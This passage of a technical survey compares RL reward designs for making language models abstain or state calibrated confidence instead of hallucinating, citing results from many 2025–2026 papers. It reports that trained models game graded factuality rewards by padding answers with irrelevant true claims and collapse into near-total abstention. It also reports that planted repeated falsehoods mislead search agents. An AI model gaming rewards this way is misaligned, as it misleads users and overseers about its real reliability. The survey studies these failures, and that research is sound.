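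The results for Qwen were similar. Without retrieval, its wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9% and its right answers fell from 22.7% to 18.6%. With retrieval, its wrong answers fell from 46.5% to 14.6%, and its right answers fell by only one percentage point.

Some of the best evidence that the TruthRL model learned when to abstain comes from CRAG questions that almost no method could answer. It abstained on 84.5% of these and got the rest wrong, while the model trained with a right-or-wrong reward got nearly all of them wrong. On questions that name the possible answers, such as which of two things is larger, TruthRL reduced wrong answers from 39.8% to 16.5%.

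TruthRL training also raised accuracy slightly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 83.0% to 84.6%, whereas R-Tuning made the same model abstain on 91.3% of them. TruthRL helped larger models too, though by less. It raised the net score of Llama 3.3 70B from 22.1 to 29.9. GPT-5 scored higher, at 36.8, but gave more wrong answers than the trained model (28.3% against 21.0%).

### Variants that worked less well

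Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and +0.5 for abstaining, and concluded that 0 was best. Their published figures for CRAG with retrieval allow a comparison at two penalties.

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

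If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention r, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. An abstention reward of +0.5 therefore sets the threshold at 0.75. Scoring abstentions 0 and wrong answers −3 gives the same threshold, and the variant trained with the +0.5 reward scores best under that scoring. The neutral reward (r = 0) did best in the test partly because the test used the same penalty for wrong answers as the training.

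Other changes failed more clearly:

- **Labelling unknown questions in advance.** This variant gave +1 for abstaining on questions that the model had failed in all 256 attempts before training. Llama's average net score with retrieval fell from 25.6 to 23.2. Wei and colleagues suggest that the labels go out of date as the model learns.
- **Judging answers with a simple rule instead of a language model.** The trained model gave wrong answers to 3.6% of CRAG questions and had a net score of −3.6, so it got essentially nothing right and abstained on the other 96%. A rule that rejects correct answers for their wording would make answering look hopeless.
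- **Rewarding good reasoning as well as good answers.** Three ways of doing this left the net score on CRAG between 35.6 and 37.0, compared with 37.2 without them.
- **Learning from a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers.** This method, called DPO, had an average net score of −10.1. Refreshing the answers between rounds raised the score to 12.6 in the third round, but it fell to −2.0 in the fourth.

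### How much abstention to buy

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the abstention reward over a wider range. They trained two small models, Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option. The threshold column below follows from the formula above.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
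|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78% | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16% |
| +0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100% | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41% |

For Qwen, the trade-off was gradual. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.3 removed 16.7 wrong answers per 100 questions but also 7.7 right ones, which is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 0.46. Granite went from almost never abstaining to abstaining on most questions, and then on all of them. The test set had only about 100 questions, so the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the jump in Granite's abstentions is far too large for that.

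Granite had the opposite problem when it had to write its own answers to mathematics questions. Before training, it abstained on 0.03% of them. With eight attempts per question, only about one question in 400 would produce an abstention, so there was almost nothing to reward. After training, Granite never abstained.

Jha and colleagues helped with this by first training the model to imitate medical answers, a random 30% of which they had replaced with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, Granite abstained on 39% of the mathematics problems, got 35% right and got 26% wrong, but the model that never learned to abstain got 66% right and 34% wrong. If a right answer earned one point and an abstention earned none, the model that never abstained would score higher unless each wrong answer lost more than about 3.9 points.

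### The abstention trap

Granite's total abstention is an example of the main failure of the ternary reward, which Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) call the "abstention trap" in *KARL*. When they trained models on Natural Questions without retrieval, most of the groups of sampled answers that affected abstention contained only wrong answers and abstentions.

In such a group, an abstention has a positive advantage as long as it earns more than a wrong answer. Early in training, most updates involving abstention therefore encourage it, and the model may stop trying questions it could have learned to answer. In the runs that updated the model after every 64 questions, the smallest batch size tested, the model quickly reached 100% abstention. At that point every reply in a group earns the same reward, so all advantages are zero and learning stops.

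KARL, released in April 2026, changes the reward for abstaining according to whether the model could be expected to answer. If at least one answer in the group is right, abstentions and wrong answers both get −1. If none is right, an abstention gets +1. Each new group gives a fresh estimate of what the model can answer, so the labels don't go out of date.

Training has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so groups with only wrong answers and abstentions have no effect on training. The other half use the new reward, which preserves some abstention. In the second stage, all questions use the new reward. The table compares the results on Natural Questions with those from the ternary reward.

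| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −16.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ternary reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% | −21.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Ternary reward | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% | 2.1 |

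KARL produced more right answers than the ternary reward, but also more wrong ones. With Llama, KARL scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is below 1.5. With Qwen, that threshold is about 0.75, so KARL has the lower net score. Gao and colleagues report KARL as better with both models because it has the higher combined score, which also penalises frequent abstention. On the other three question sets they tested, KARL had the higher net score with both models.

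The extra wrong answers probably come from KARL's rule that a question counts as answerable if the model gets it right even once. If a model answers a question correctly one time in ten, a group of eight answers has a 57% chance of containing a correct one. When it does, KARL would penalize abstention, even though nine in ten of the model's answers to that question are wrong.

Both kinds of reward in the first stage seem necessary. When Gao and colleagues used only the simple reward in that stage, Llama permanently stopped abstaining and ended with 55.5% right and 44.5% wrong. Using only the new reward lowered its share of right answers to 36.0%.

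### Changing the strength of the signal

In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (May 2026) object that the ternary reward gives every abstention 0, however hard the question. They propose a reward for abstaining of 1 − 2p, where p is the share of right answers among the attempts in a group, not counting abstentions. This reward is +1 if every attempt failed and −1 if every attempt succeeded.

Using this reward directly also changes the group's mean. In a group with one right answer, two wrong ones and an abstention, p is 1/3, so the abstention would earn 0.33 instead of 0, and the right answer's advantage would fall from 1.51 to 1.35. This weakens the training signal where it is most useful, because right answers to hard questions are rare. In a trial, average accuracy fell by 0.76 percentage points.

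TIAR avoids this by calculating the advantages with the ordinary ternary reward and then adding 1 − 2p to each abstention's advantage. In the example, the abstention's advantage rises from 0.30 to 0.63 and the others stay the same. The adjustment changes only how strongly the model learns, because abstaining is still better than answering exactly when the chance of being right is below 50%.

The evidence that TIAR improves on the ternary reward is weak. Pan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 656 questions for 20 steps and tested it on AbstentionBench, a collection of questions, some of which a model should decline. TIAR identified those questions better than the ternary reward on 17 of the benchmark's 31 parts, and average accuracy was almost the same (72.6% and 72.7%). Each result comes from a single run.

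TIAR also conflicts with KARL's diagnosis. In a group with three wrong answers and one abstention, TIAR raises the abstention's advantage from 1.73 to 2.73, while the first stage of KARL removes the signal from many such groups. If these groups do cause the collapse, TIAR should make it more likely in a longer run, but Pan and colleagues didn't test this.

### Why a silent model stays silent

Many training methods include a KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards its original version. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, August 2026) showed that this pull can disappear along with the reward signal, so the penalty may not prevent a collapse.

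Let s be the probability that the model answers a question, v the internal score that determines s, and v₀ the original value of v. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, the two forces on v are

push from the reward = s(1 − s) × [(1 + L)p − L]

pull towards the original = s(1 − s) × β(v₀ − v),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Both contain the factor s(1 − s), which approaches zero as the model stops answering.

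For example, suppose the model would get a question right 90% of the time, L = 1, and the original model answered it 88% of the time. When s is 0.5, the reward's push towards answering is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and the pull back towards the original model is about 0.50β. When s is 0.001, the push is only 0.0008 and the pull 0.009β. Both are close to zero, even though the model is now much further from where it started.

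The collapse needs three conditions, and removing any one prevents it in the cases that Che and colleagues analysed:

1. Answering every question would lose points on average.
2. The model's willingness to answer depends on an internal signal that all questions share, so pressure from hard questions also silences it on easy ones.
3. Abstaining is one of the actions that the model tries during training.

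A developer could easily miss the problem because the average reward rises from below zero towards zero as the model stops answering, which makes the training curve look like progress.

GRPO causes another problem when answers become rare. Suppose a group of eight has seven abstentions and one wrong answer. The wrong answer's advantage is −√7, or about −2.65, whether the penalty is 1 or 9, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. A single right answer among seven abstentions gets +2.65. The model is then effectively learning with a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 0.5, regardless of the penalty the developer set.

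Che and colleagues produced the collapse in Qwen2.5 1.5B using a training method without that division, so GRPO can't be the only cause. They built a mixture of easy and hard questions where answering every question would lose points. In all three runs, the model's median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, measured on 500 separate questions that it could answer. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

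In a control run that removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. This is good evidence that the reward signal from hard questions made the model abstain on easy ones. A single run with a 7B model also collapsed to nearly total abstention within ten steps and stayed there for about 6,000 steps. Its median then recovered to 1.0, but it still answered only 65% of the time on average.

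The first condition also fits the results of Jha and colleagues. Before training, and without the option to abstain, Granite got 46.8% of the medical questions right. That is above the two lower thresholds in their table and below the two higher ones, at which Granite abstained on most or all questions. Qwen started at 67.5%, above all four thresholds, and never collapsed into abstaining like this.

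Positive starting scores may also explain why TruthRL avoided a collapse into abstention. With retrieval, both of its models started with positive net scores on CRAG. But Qwen started at −17.4 without retrieval and still did not collapse, though it ended up abstaining on 66% of CRAG questions, so a negative starting score is not enough to cause a collapse. Che and colleagues add that the fault in GRPO does not harm TruthRL or TIAR, because both use a penalty of 1.

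The experiments have limits. Che and colleagues made the model choose between two particular first tokens, one for answering and one for refusing, and didn't test refusals in free text. They also chose training mixtures that met the first condition, though that condition is not unusual, since most models had negative net scores when AA-Omniscience launched.

Their fix is to make the model answer every question during training and report a confidence. When someone uses the model, a program compares that confidence with the threshold. In the 1.5B model, this training raised the share of questions answered from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%. After training, the 7B model answered 98% of questions and reached 94% accuracy. A simple classifier computed the confidence from the model's internal activity, so it is unclear whether a confidence stated in words would work as well.

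### Rewarding an honest probability

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already trained models to state their confidence in words. Their method, RLCR, never requires the model to abstain. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and earns

reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how far a forecast was from the outcome.

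If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

The expected reward has slope 2(p − q) with respect to the stated confidence q, so it is highest when q equals p, the actual chance of being right, and falls on either side. If that chance is 70%, stating 0.7 earns 0.49 on average, stating 0.9 earns 0.45, and stating 1 earns 0.40.

An honest model earns p² on average, which increases with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Other scoring rules that reward honest confidence can fail to encourage this choice. If a logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, a model that honestly reported a 30% chance of being right would earn about −0.31 on average. It would do better to give an answer it knew was wrong and report a confidence of 0, which would earn 0.

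Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, after removing one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They trained a second copy with an ordinary reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. The calibration error below is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and the AUROC is calculated from the stated confidence.

| Test | Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
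|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA | Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other question sets | None | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Six other question sets | Ordinary reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other question sets | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR made the model's confidence far more accurate while barely changing how often its answers were right. After separate training on mathematics, it reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from asking the model to consider its uncertainty. When the model with ordinary training received the same instructions to analyse its confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

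However, an AUROC of 0.69 is modest for deciding when to abstain. On mathematics, a separate classifier trained to predict the ordinary model's mistakes reached 0.78, compared with 0.67 for RLCR. The RLCR model also remained overconfident on unfamiliar kinds of questions, and its confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 1. Its calibration error was 0.21, so a developer can't assume that answers with confidence above 0.9 will be right 90% of the time.

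Still, a stated probability has a practical advantage over a trained refusal. The ternary reward fixes the penalty for wrong answers before training, but a developer can apply any threshold to a probability afterwards. A program can compare the probability with the threshold, so the model doesn't have to follow the threshold itself, which Moon's small models had trouble doing.

Che and colleagues recommend changing the formula to give correctness more weight than the Brier score. Damani and colleagues weight them equally, so the expected reward is p², which is almost flat near zero. A model that is nearly always wrong on a question therefore gains little from a small improvement.

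*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) also uses a program to decide when the model should abstain, but the program decides while the model is still reasoning. A small classifier estimates the chance that the final answer will be right, and the program stops the model when the estimate falls below a set value. On difficult mathematics problems, Phi-3 was right 16% of the time when it answered everything. When the program stopped 90% of its attempts, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the other methods tested.

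### Known answers and missing evidence

All of these rewards need questions with known answers and a judge that can recognise a correct answer however it is worded. TruthRL collapsed with a rule-based judge, which shows how important this ability is. The judge in TIAR was an 8B model that had agreed with human judges 82.3% of the time in an earlier check, so some of its rewards were probably wrong.

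The training also depends on variation within a group. If a model gives the same false answer every time, all the rewards are −1, so the advantages are zero. These are the self-consistent errors that repeated sampling also fails to detect. RLCR can still lower the model's confidence in such an answer during training if its stated confidence varies between attempts. On a new question, however, the model can rely only on its internal signals, which often fail to detect such errors.

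Ternary rewards therefore teach a model to act on its pattern confidence, and RLCR teaches it to report that confidence more accurately, but neither teaches it to obtain evidence. Even in TruthRL's runs with retrieval, a correct answer earned +1 whether it came from the documents or from memory. A model that can search can look for evidence instead of guessing or abstaining, and *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) adapts the reward for abstaining to such models.

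## Rewards that check answers against retrieved documents

The rewards in the previous section need questions with known answers, so they don't work for a biography, which has no answer key. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) instead checks answers against retrieved web pages. Its *binary retrieval-augmented reward* is 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between the whole answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 if it finds any.

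### How the reward works

Chen and colleagues first collected real user prompts that call for checkable facts. They saved up to ten web pages for each prompt and dropped prompts with fewer than three. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The model writes eight answers to a prompt from memory, without seeing the pages.
2. For each answer, a search program picks the eight most relevant passages from the saved pages.
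3. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, reads the prompt, the answer and the passages together and looks for contradictions.
4. The answer earns 1 or 0, and GRPO updates the model, with a KL penalty.

In the invented biography of Elna Torvik, the wrong opening year alone would reduce the reward to 0, although every other claim was true.

### Why graded scores are easy to game

A graded reward, such as the share of claims that the evidence supports, gives partial credit, but a model can raise that share without correcting any errors. An answer with 19 true claims and 1 false one scores 0.95, and adding 20 trivial true claims raises the score to 39/40, or 0.975. A binary reward would give both versions 0 because each contains a false claim.

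Models do learn to pad their answers this way. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that after training with one graded reward, a model's answers won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's, partly because some facts were off topic. With another version of the reward, they won 36.9%, because true but irrelevant general statements had inflated the scores. Combining factual precision with a reward for relevance raised the win rate to 54.4%.

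Amatya and colleagues trained a model with a reward of this type, and 36% of its biographies contained supported claims that were irrelevant to the prompt. One part of the reward was S/(1 + T), where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. An answer with 4 supported claims out of 5 scores 0.67, and one with 40 out of 50 scores 0.78, so the longer answer scores higher at the same precision.

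One remedy is to subtract a small penalty, ε, for each claim. In *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), a true claim scores 1 − ε and a false one −ε. Adding a claim with probability p of being true changes the expected reward by p − ε. This applies the abstention rule to single claims, since adding one raises the expected reward only if p is above ε.

Chen and colleagues tried three compromises between graded and binary rewards, and all three lowered answer quality. For example, when they rewarded the share of claims that the documents did not contradict, the model wrote true but less relevant statements. They conclude that the reward has to be based on the answer as a whole, with no partial credit.

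However, the binary reward favours short answers. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing, an answer with 10 claims earns the reward 60% of the time and one with 30 claims only 21% of the time. In one experiment with a weak KL penalty, the model learned to write brief, uninformative answers. Tripling the penalty prevented this.

### Results

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 reasoning models with 4 and 8 billion weights. All results here are for the 8B model. The long answers in the table are biographies and descriptions of real people, places and things. The short answers are to questions from PopQA, which covers more and less popular subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. In AlpacaEval, a model judges the quality of chat replies.

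| Training | Unsupported claims, long answers | Wrong, short answers | AlpacaEval | Average of ten skill tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Preferred and rejected answers (DPO) | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Graded reward (VeriScore) | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

The binary reward reduced errors most and largely preserved the model's other skills, including mathematics and programming. The smaller model's unsupported claims fell from 66.2% to 37.7%, while its average skill score fell only from 58.7 to 58.2. The skills held up partly because Chen and colleagues stopped training if the score on any skill test fell by more than 10%.

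The 8B model's biographies became shorter mainly because they included fewer incorrect claims. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

On short questions, the model learned to abstain. The shares below follow from the published error rates, abstention rates and accuracy on attempted questions.

| Test | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
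|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | None | 20% | 71% | 8% |
| PopQA | Binary reward | 18% | 27% | 55% |
| GPQA | None | 49% | 50% | 1% |
| GPQA | Binary reward | 44% | 28% | 28% |

On PopQA, the model gave about 2 fewer right answers per 100 questions but avoided 44 wrong ones, which is worthwhile at almost any penalty for wrong answers. With a penalty of 1, it still answered too often and would score −9.

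The model didn't abstain on everything, which is surprising because "I don't know" contradicts no document and so earns 1, the same as a right answer. In the open rubric of Kalai and colleagues, this corresponds to a threshold of 1, so answering never has a higher expected reward than abstaining. Only the KL penalty discourages the model from always abstaining. Chen and colleagues argue that the smallest change to the original model that earns the reward is to keep the answers it is confident about and abstain on the rest. If so, the effective threshold depends on the strength of the penalty and the original model's behavior, and a developer can't set it directly.

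Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, reran the binary reward to compare it with their own method and found much smaller gains on long answers. Their score, which combines precision with the number of supported claims, fell from 60.6 to 59.7 for Qwen3-4B, barely changed for Qwen3-8B (65.6 to 65.8), and rose from 61.5 to 68.1 for Llama 3.1 8B. A graded reward did about as well as the binary one on all three models.

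Whether a score counts detail can't easily explain the difference between the two teams' results. Chen and colleagues' 8B model kept nearly all its correct claims, so its higher precision should also have raised a score that combines precision and detail. The teams used different judges and evidence, which may matter more. Amatya and colleagues found that the choice of judge and evidence moved scores more than any of the five other training methods they reproduced. None of those methods significantly beat the original model on their common benchmark. The direction of Chen and colleagues' result is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

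### "No contradiction" and "supported"

The checker's instructions give an answer full marks even if it contains information missing from the documents, as long as nothing contradicts it. SAFE, by contrast, requires support for every claim. The last row of the table adds an invented prize to the Torvik example.

| Claim | True? | What the documents contain | Passes if support is required | Passes if only contradictions count |
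|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was born in Bergen | Yes | The same birthplace | Yes | Yes |
| Her bridge opened in 1956 | No | The year 1958 | No | No |
| She taught evening classes | Yes | Nothing | No | Yes |
| She won a national prize in 1960 | No | Nothing | No | Yes |

The weaker standard avoids penalizing true claims when the search misses the evidence for them. If all the retrieved passages are irrelevant, all eight answers earn 1 and the model learns nothing from them, which is better than learning something false. But an invented detail also passes whenever the documents don't address it. Song and colleagues found evidence contradicting very few of the claims they studied, and many remained unsettled, so this kind of checker would have passed nearly all of them.

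Claims that the saved pages neither support nor contradict may be especially common in this training. Chen and colleagues found the pages by searching with a reference answer to each prompt, so the pages may not cover other claims the model makes up. They also dropped prompts with few pages, which removed some of the obscure subjects on which models invent the most.

A model could therefore learn to replace claims that the documents contradict with claims that nobody can check. The tests provide some evidence against this, because they counted a claim in a long answer as correct only if documents supported it, a stricter standard than the reward's, and unsupported claims still fell sharply. However, the tests mostly concern named people and things, and they extract only verifiable claims, so they would not detect vaguer writing. The steady AlpacaEval score suggests that answers did not become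 vaguer, but it is not good evidence against invented claims. In one example, correcting a factual error raised a model judge's rating by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

### Checker errors and cost

With an all-or-nothing reward, a single mistake by the checker can change the reward for a whole answer. If a checker wrongly objected to 1% of true claims, independently of one another, an answer with 30 true claims would lose its reward 26% of the time. Qwen3-32B also belongs to the same family as the models it checked, so it may accept some of their false claims. The improvement isn't only in passing Qwen3-32B's checks, though, because OpenAI models judged the final long-answer tests.

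The checker is needed only during training, where a typical run had 2,000 steps with 16 prompts each and eight answers per prompt, or 256,000 checks in total. Chen and colleagues saved money by storing the pages in advance and checking each answer in a single pass, which made training two to four times faster than checking claims one by one.

### AWA-RL and agents that search

A search agent writes queries, reads the results, and decides whether to search again or answer. Developers usually train these agents by rewarding only right answers, so an agent whose search has failed loses nothing by guessing. *BAPO* (2026) reports that agents trained this way almost never say they don't know. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) deleted the passages that contained the answers and found that Qwen2.5 7B abstained on 47% of questions before this training but only 3% to 14% afterwards.

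*To Answer or to Abstain*, released in July 2026, proposes AWA-RL (Abstention-Aware Reinforcement Learning). Before this training, the researchers use the agent's earlier attempts to estimate p, its chance of getting each question right. During training, a right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and an abstention earns 1 − p.

On an easy question, where p is 0.8, abstaining earns 0.2 and answering earns 0.8 on average. On a hard question, where p is 0.1, abstaining earns 0.9 and answering earns 0.1. The agent should therefore answer the first and abstain on the second.

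But p describes earlier attempts, not what the agent has found this time, so the reward ties abstention to the question's usual difficulty even when the evidence points the other way. If the agent's chance of being right after searching is q, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when q is above 1 − p. That threshold is 20% for the easy question and 90% for the hard one, which correspond to penalties (L) of 0.25 and 9. The reward therefore favors guessing on the easy question even when the search has turned up little, and abstaining on the hard one even when good documents make the agent 85% sure.

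Two adjustments soften this. The first replaces p with p^γ, where γ is a "courage" factor. With γ at 0.2, the reward for abstaining on the hard question falls from 0.9 to 0.37. The second lowers the reward for abstaining when the agent refuses more often than its estimated ability implies, and raises it when the agent refuses too rarely.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B to imitate 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model, then applied different rewards. The table shows averages over three sets of questions that require combining several facts. The figures for wrong answers and net scores are calculated from the published rates.

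| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% | 11.6 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% | 21.5 |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 43.8% | 14.1% | 42.1% | 29.7 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% | 25.0 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% | 29.9 |

With γ at 0.2, AWA-RL lost 2.3 right answers per 100 questions but avoided 15.7 wrong ones. It gave 4.1 more right answers than the agent trained with the fixed reward of 0.2, with almost the same number of wrong ones. This advantage nearly disappears among the more cautious agents, where the net scores are 29.7 and 29.9. AWA-RL's clearer benefit is stability. Without the imitation stage, a fixed reward of only 0.05 made the agent abstain on 99.9% of questions, while AWA-RL avoided this collapse.

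An outside test by Yang and colleagues was less favourable. They gave the released AWA-RL agent questions whose evidence they had deleted, and it never explicitly abstained. However, they allowed only four searches, and in 59.6% of cases the agent tried to run a fifth, so many of these failures were unfinished searches rather than guesses (26.8% were wrong answers). More puzzlingly, it abstained on about 1% or fewer of ordinary questions, far below the 19.2% in the table, though the search limit may explain some of that gap too.

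### Rewarding the agent for finding the source

AWA-RL checks the final answer against a known one and gives a separate reward based on the document passages the agent cites. A model checks whether those passages contain every step needed to reach the answer, and subtracts points for irrelevant citations. This encourages the agent to base its answer on evidence, though it can't guarantee that the evidence is good.

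Poor evidence can mislead agents through repetition. Yang and colleagues added eight paraphrased copies of a false claim to the searchable text, and agents then abandoned 58% to 73% of the answers they had previously got right. Three agents studied more closely accepted the false claim 25% to 34% of the time when they had retrieved the original source, and 70% to 85% when they had not. The copies misled agents mainly by pushing the source out of the search results and leading agents to stop searching early.

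Yang and colleagues give a right answer the full reward of 1 only if the agent retrieved the original source, and 0.25 otherwise. A wrong answer loses 0.1, and abstaining on an answerable question earns 0. With the source, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining if the chance of being right is above 9% (0.1/1.1). Without it, the chance must be above 29% (0.1/0.35).

Their agent adopted the repeated falsehood in 28.9% of cases, compared with 58.6% for AWA-RL. Removing the condition about the source barely changed that rate, so most of the gain probably came from the example searches and from practice on texts with planted falsehoods. The agent was also poor at noticing missing evidence. It abstained on 37.6% of questions when the source was missing and on 27.8% when it was available.

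### What remains without a search

When a model trained with the binary reward later answers from memory, nobody has checked its new claim against a source, so a reader has no evidence confidence in that claim, regardless of the training. The model's record on similar questions still provides some information. After training, 40% of its attempted PopQA answers were right, compared with 22% before, but these figures don't show whether a particular answer is right.

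The experiments suggest that training mainly improved the model's choice of what to say. When Chen and colleagues required the 8B model to answer every question, its accuracy was almost the same before and after training, at 20.2% and 20.6% on PopQA and 48.2% and 48.8% on GPQA. The documents had taught it hardly any new facts that these tests could detect. Instead, its pattern confidence had become a better guide to which of its remembered answers were correct. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes this aim explicit by basing its reward on knowledge that the original model can already express correctly. It also avoids the need to search during training.

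Luo and colleagues used web searches to label the steps in a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then trained the model to write these labels itself and base its answer on the reliable steps. Their method allows a direct comparison between using documents in training and using them when the model answers.

| Qwen3-8B | Biographies | FAVA (information-seeking questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no documents | 39.9 | 71.2 |
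| Trained on checked labels, no documents | 49.7 | 73.4 |
| Original model, with documents | 84.4 | 73.2 |
| Trained model, with documents | 86.5 | 76.4 |

For biographies, supplying documents raised the score by 44.5 points, while training on labels derived from documents raised it by only 9.8. On FAVA the two gains were about equal. The difference for biographies is probably because the model has stored too little information about the people in them, and training it to be more cautious can't add the missing facts.

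These results can't show how the trained models handle very familiar falsehoods. If every answer in the group repeats a false claim, the model gets no signal to drop it, as with the ternary reward. A better test would use questions whose most familiar answer is wrong, or whose answer has changed since pretraining. A model that had only tuned its pattern confidence would probably still answer many of them confidently.
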